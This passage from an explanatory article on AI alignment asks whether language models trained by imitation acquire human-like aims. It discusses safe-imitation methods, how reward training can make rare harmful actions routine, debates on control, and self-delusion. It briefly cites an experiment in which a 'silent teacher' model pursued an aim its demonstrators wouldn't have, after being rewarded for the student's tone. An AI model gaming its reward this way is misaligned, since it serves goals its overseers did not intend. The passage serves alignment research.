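Their proposed solution is an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the demonstrator gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If one plausible theory rules out an action, the imitator never takes it. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed this method in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) and proved that the requests for help become rarer over time. This is another way to consult the demonstrator about situations that the recordings don't cover, but nobody has found a practical version for language models.

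Two of the same researchers, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, also wrote the paper describing imitation as probably safe. The two positions are compatible because a pure imitator takes a one-in-a-million action about one time in a million, while reward training can search for that action and make it routine. The missing coverage also allows errors to compound, but the new aim comes from the reward.

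This limits what the optimistic argument can show about current assistants and agents, which were trained with rewards. Byrnes urged researchers who think language models are safe to re-examine their reasons whenever the training method changes. Belrose replied that the case for control doesn't depend on AI resembling a language model, because developers can directly adjust a network's internal connections under many training methods. However, this argument is about control and no longer relies on the model having imitated people.

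### Has any experiment shown a change of aims?

None of the experiments on compounding errors, causal confusion or self-delusion in language models shows that these failures gave a model new aims. The models that copied failed calls or defended their own false statements were doing a recognizable task badly. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment pursued something its demonstrators wouldn't have, but the experimenters had rewarded it for the student's tone.

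This is only weak evidence that the failures leave aims unchanged, because nearly all the experiments measured accuracy. A better test would train imitators on recordings that fit either of two goals, then let them act where the goals conflict. It would also vary how much of the context the imitators had written themselves. If self-delusion can change aims, a model that happened to take a step toward one goal should pursue that goal more consistently afterwards than a model that read the same step in someone else's text.

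The failures therefore cast more doubt on whether models will act as competently as people in unfamiliar situations than on whether they will have similar aims. The argument for similar aims has a different weakness, because the same recorded behavior can fit more than one motive.

### People imitate too

Human children also learn by copying, and people don't expect this to give them inhuman aims. Byrnes argues that the resemblance to pretraining is superficial, because people imitate others out of a desire shaped by past rewards, whereas a pretrained model produces human-like text without any such desire.

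Kaj Sotala replied that people also sometimes act out a prediction. In an example from police psychology, an officer fixated on the possibility of having to shoot may fire after the suspect has surrendered. Byrnes answered that safety depends on the whole system, not on whether one part of it works by prediction.

People also see the results of their own actions. Adults learn most of their science from books, as a language model does, but as children they spent years dropping things and testing their parents' limits. Their brains also make a copy of each motor command, which Ortega and colleagues compare to their own remedy for self-delusion.

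A transformer has no such copy. If nothing in the text marks the author, its internal state after a sentence is the same whether the model or a person wrote the sentence. The model could detect that it would have been likely to write the sentence, but that wouldn't prove that it did.

The comparison is limited because the brain can use a copy of a motor command to recognize a movement as its own, but not to judge whether a statement is well founded. A doctor knows whether a report rests on a scan because they remember looking at one, though people's memories of their own reasons are far from perfect. Labeling every word a model writes would let it identify who made a claim, but it would still need a record of what the claim was based on.
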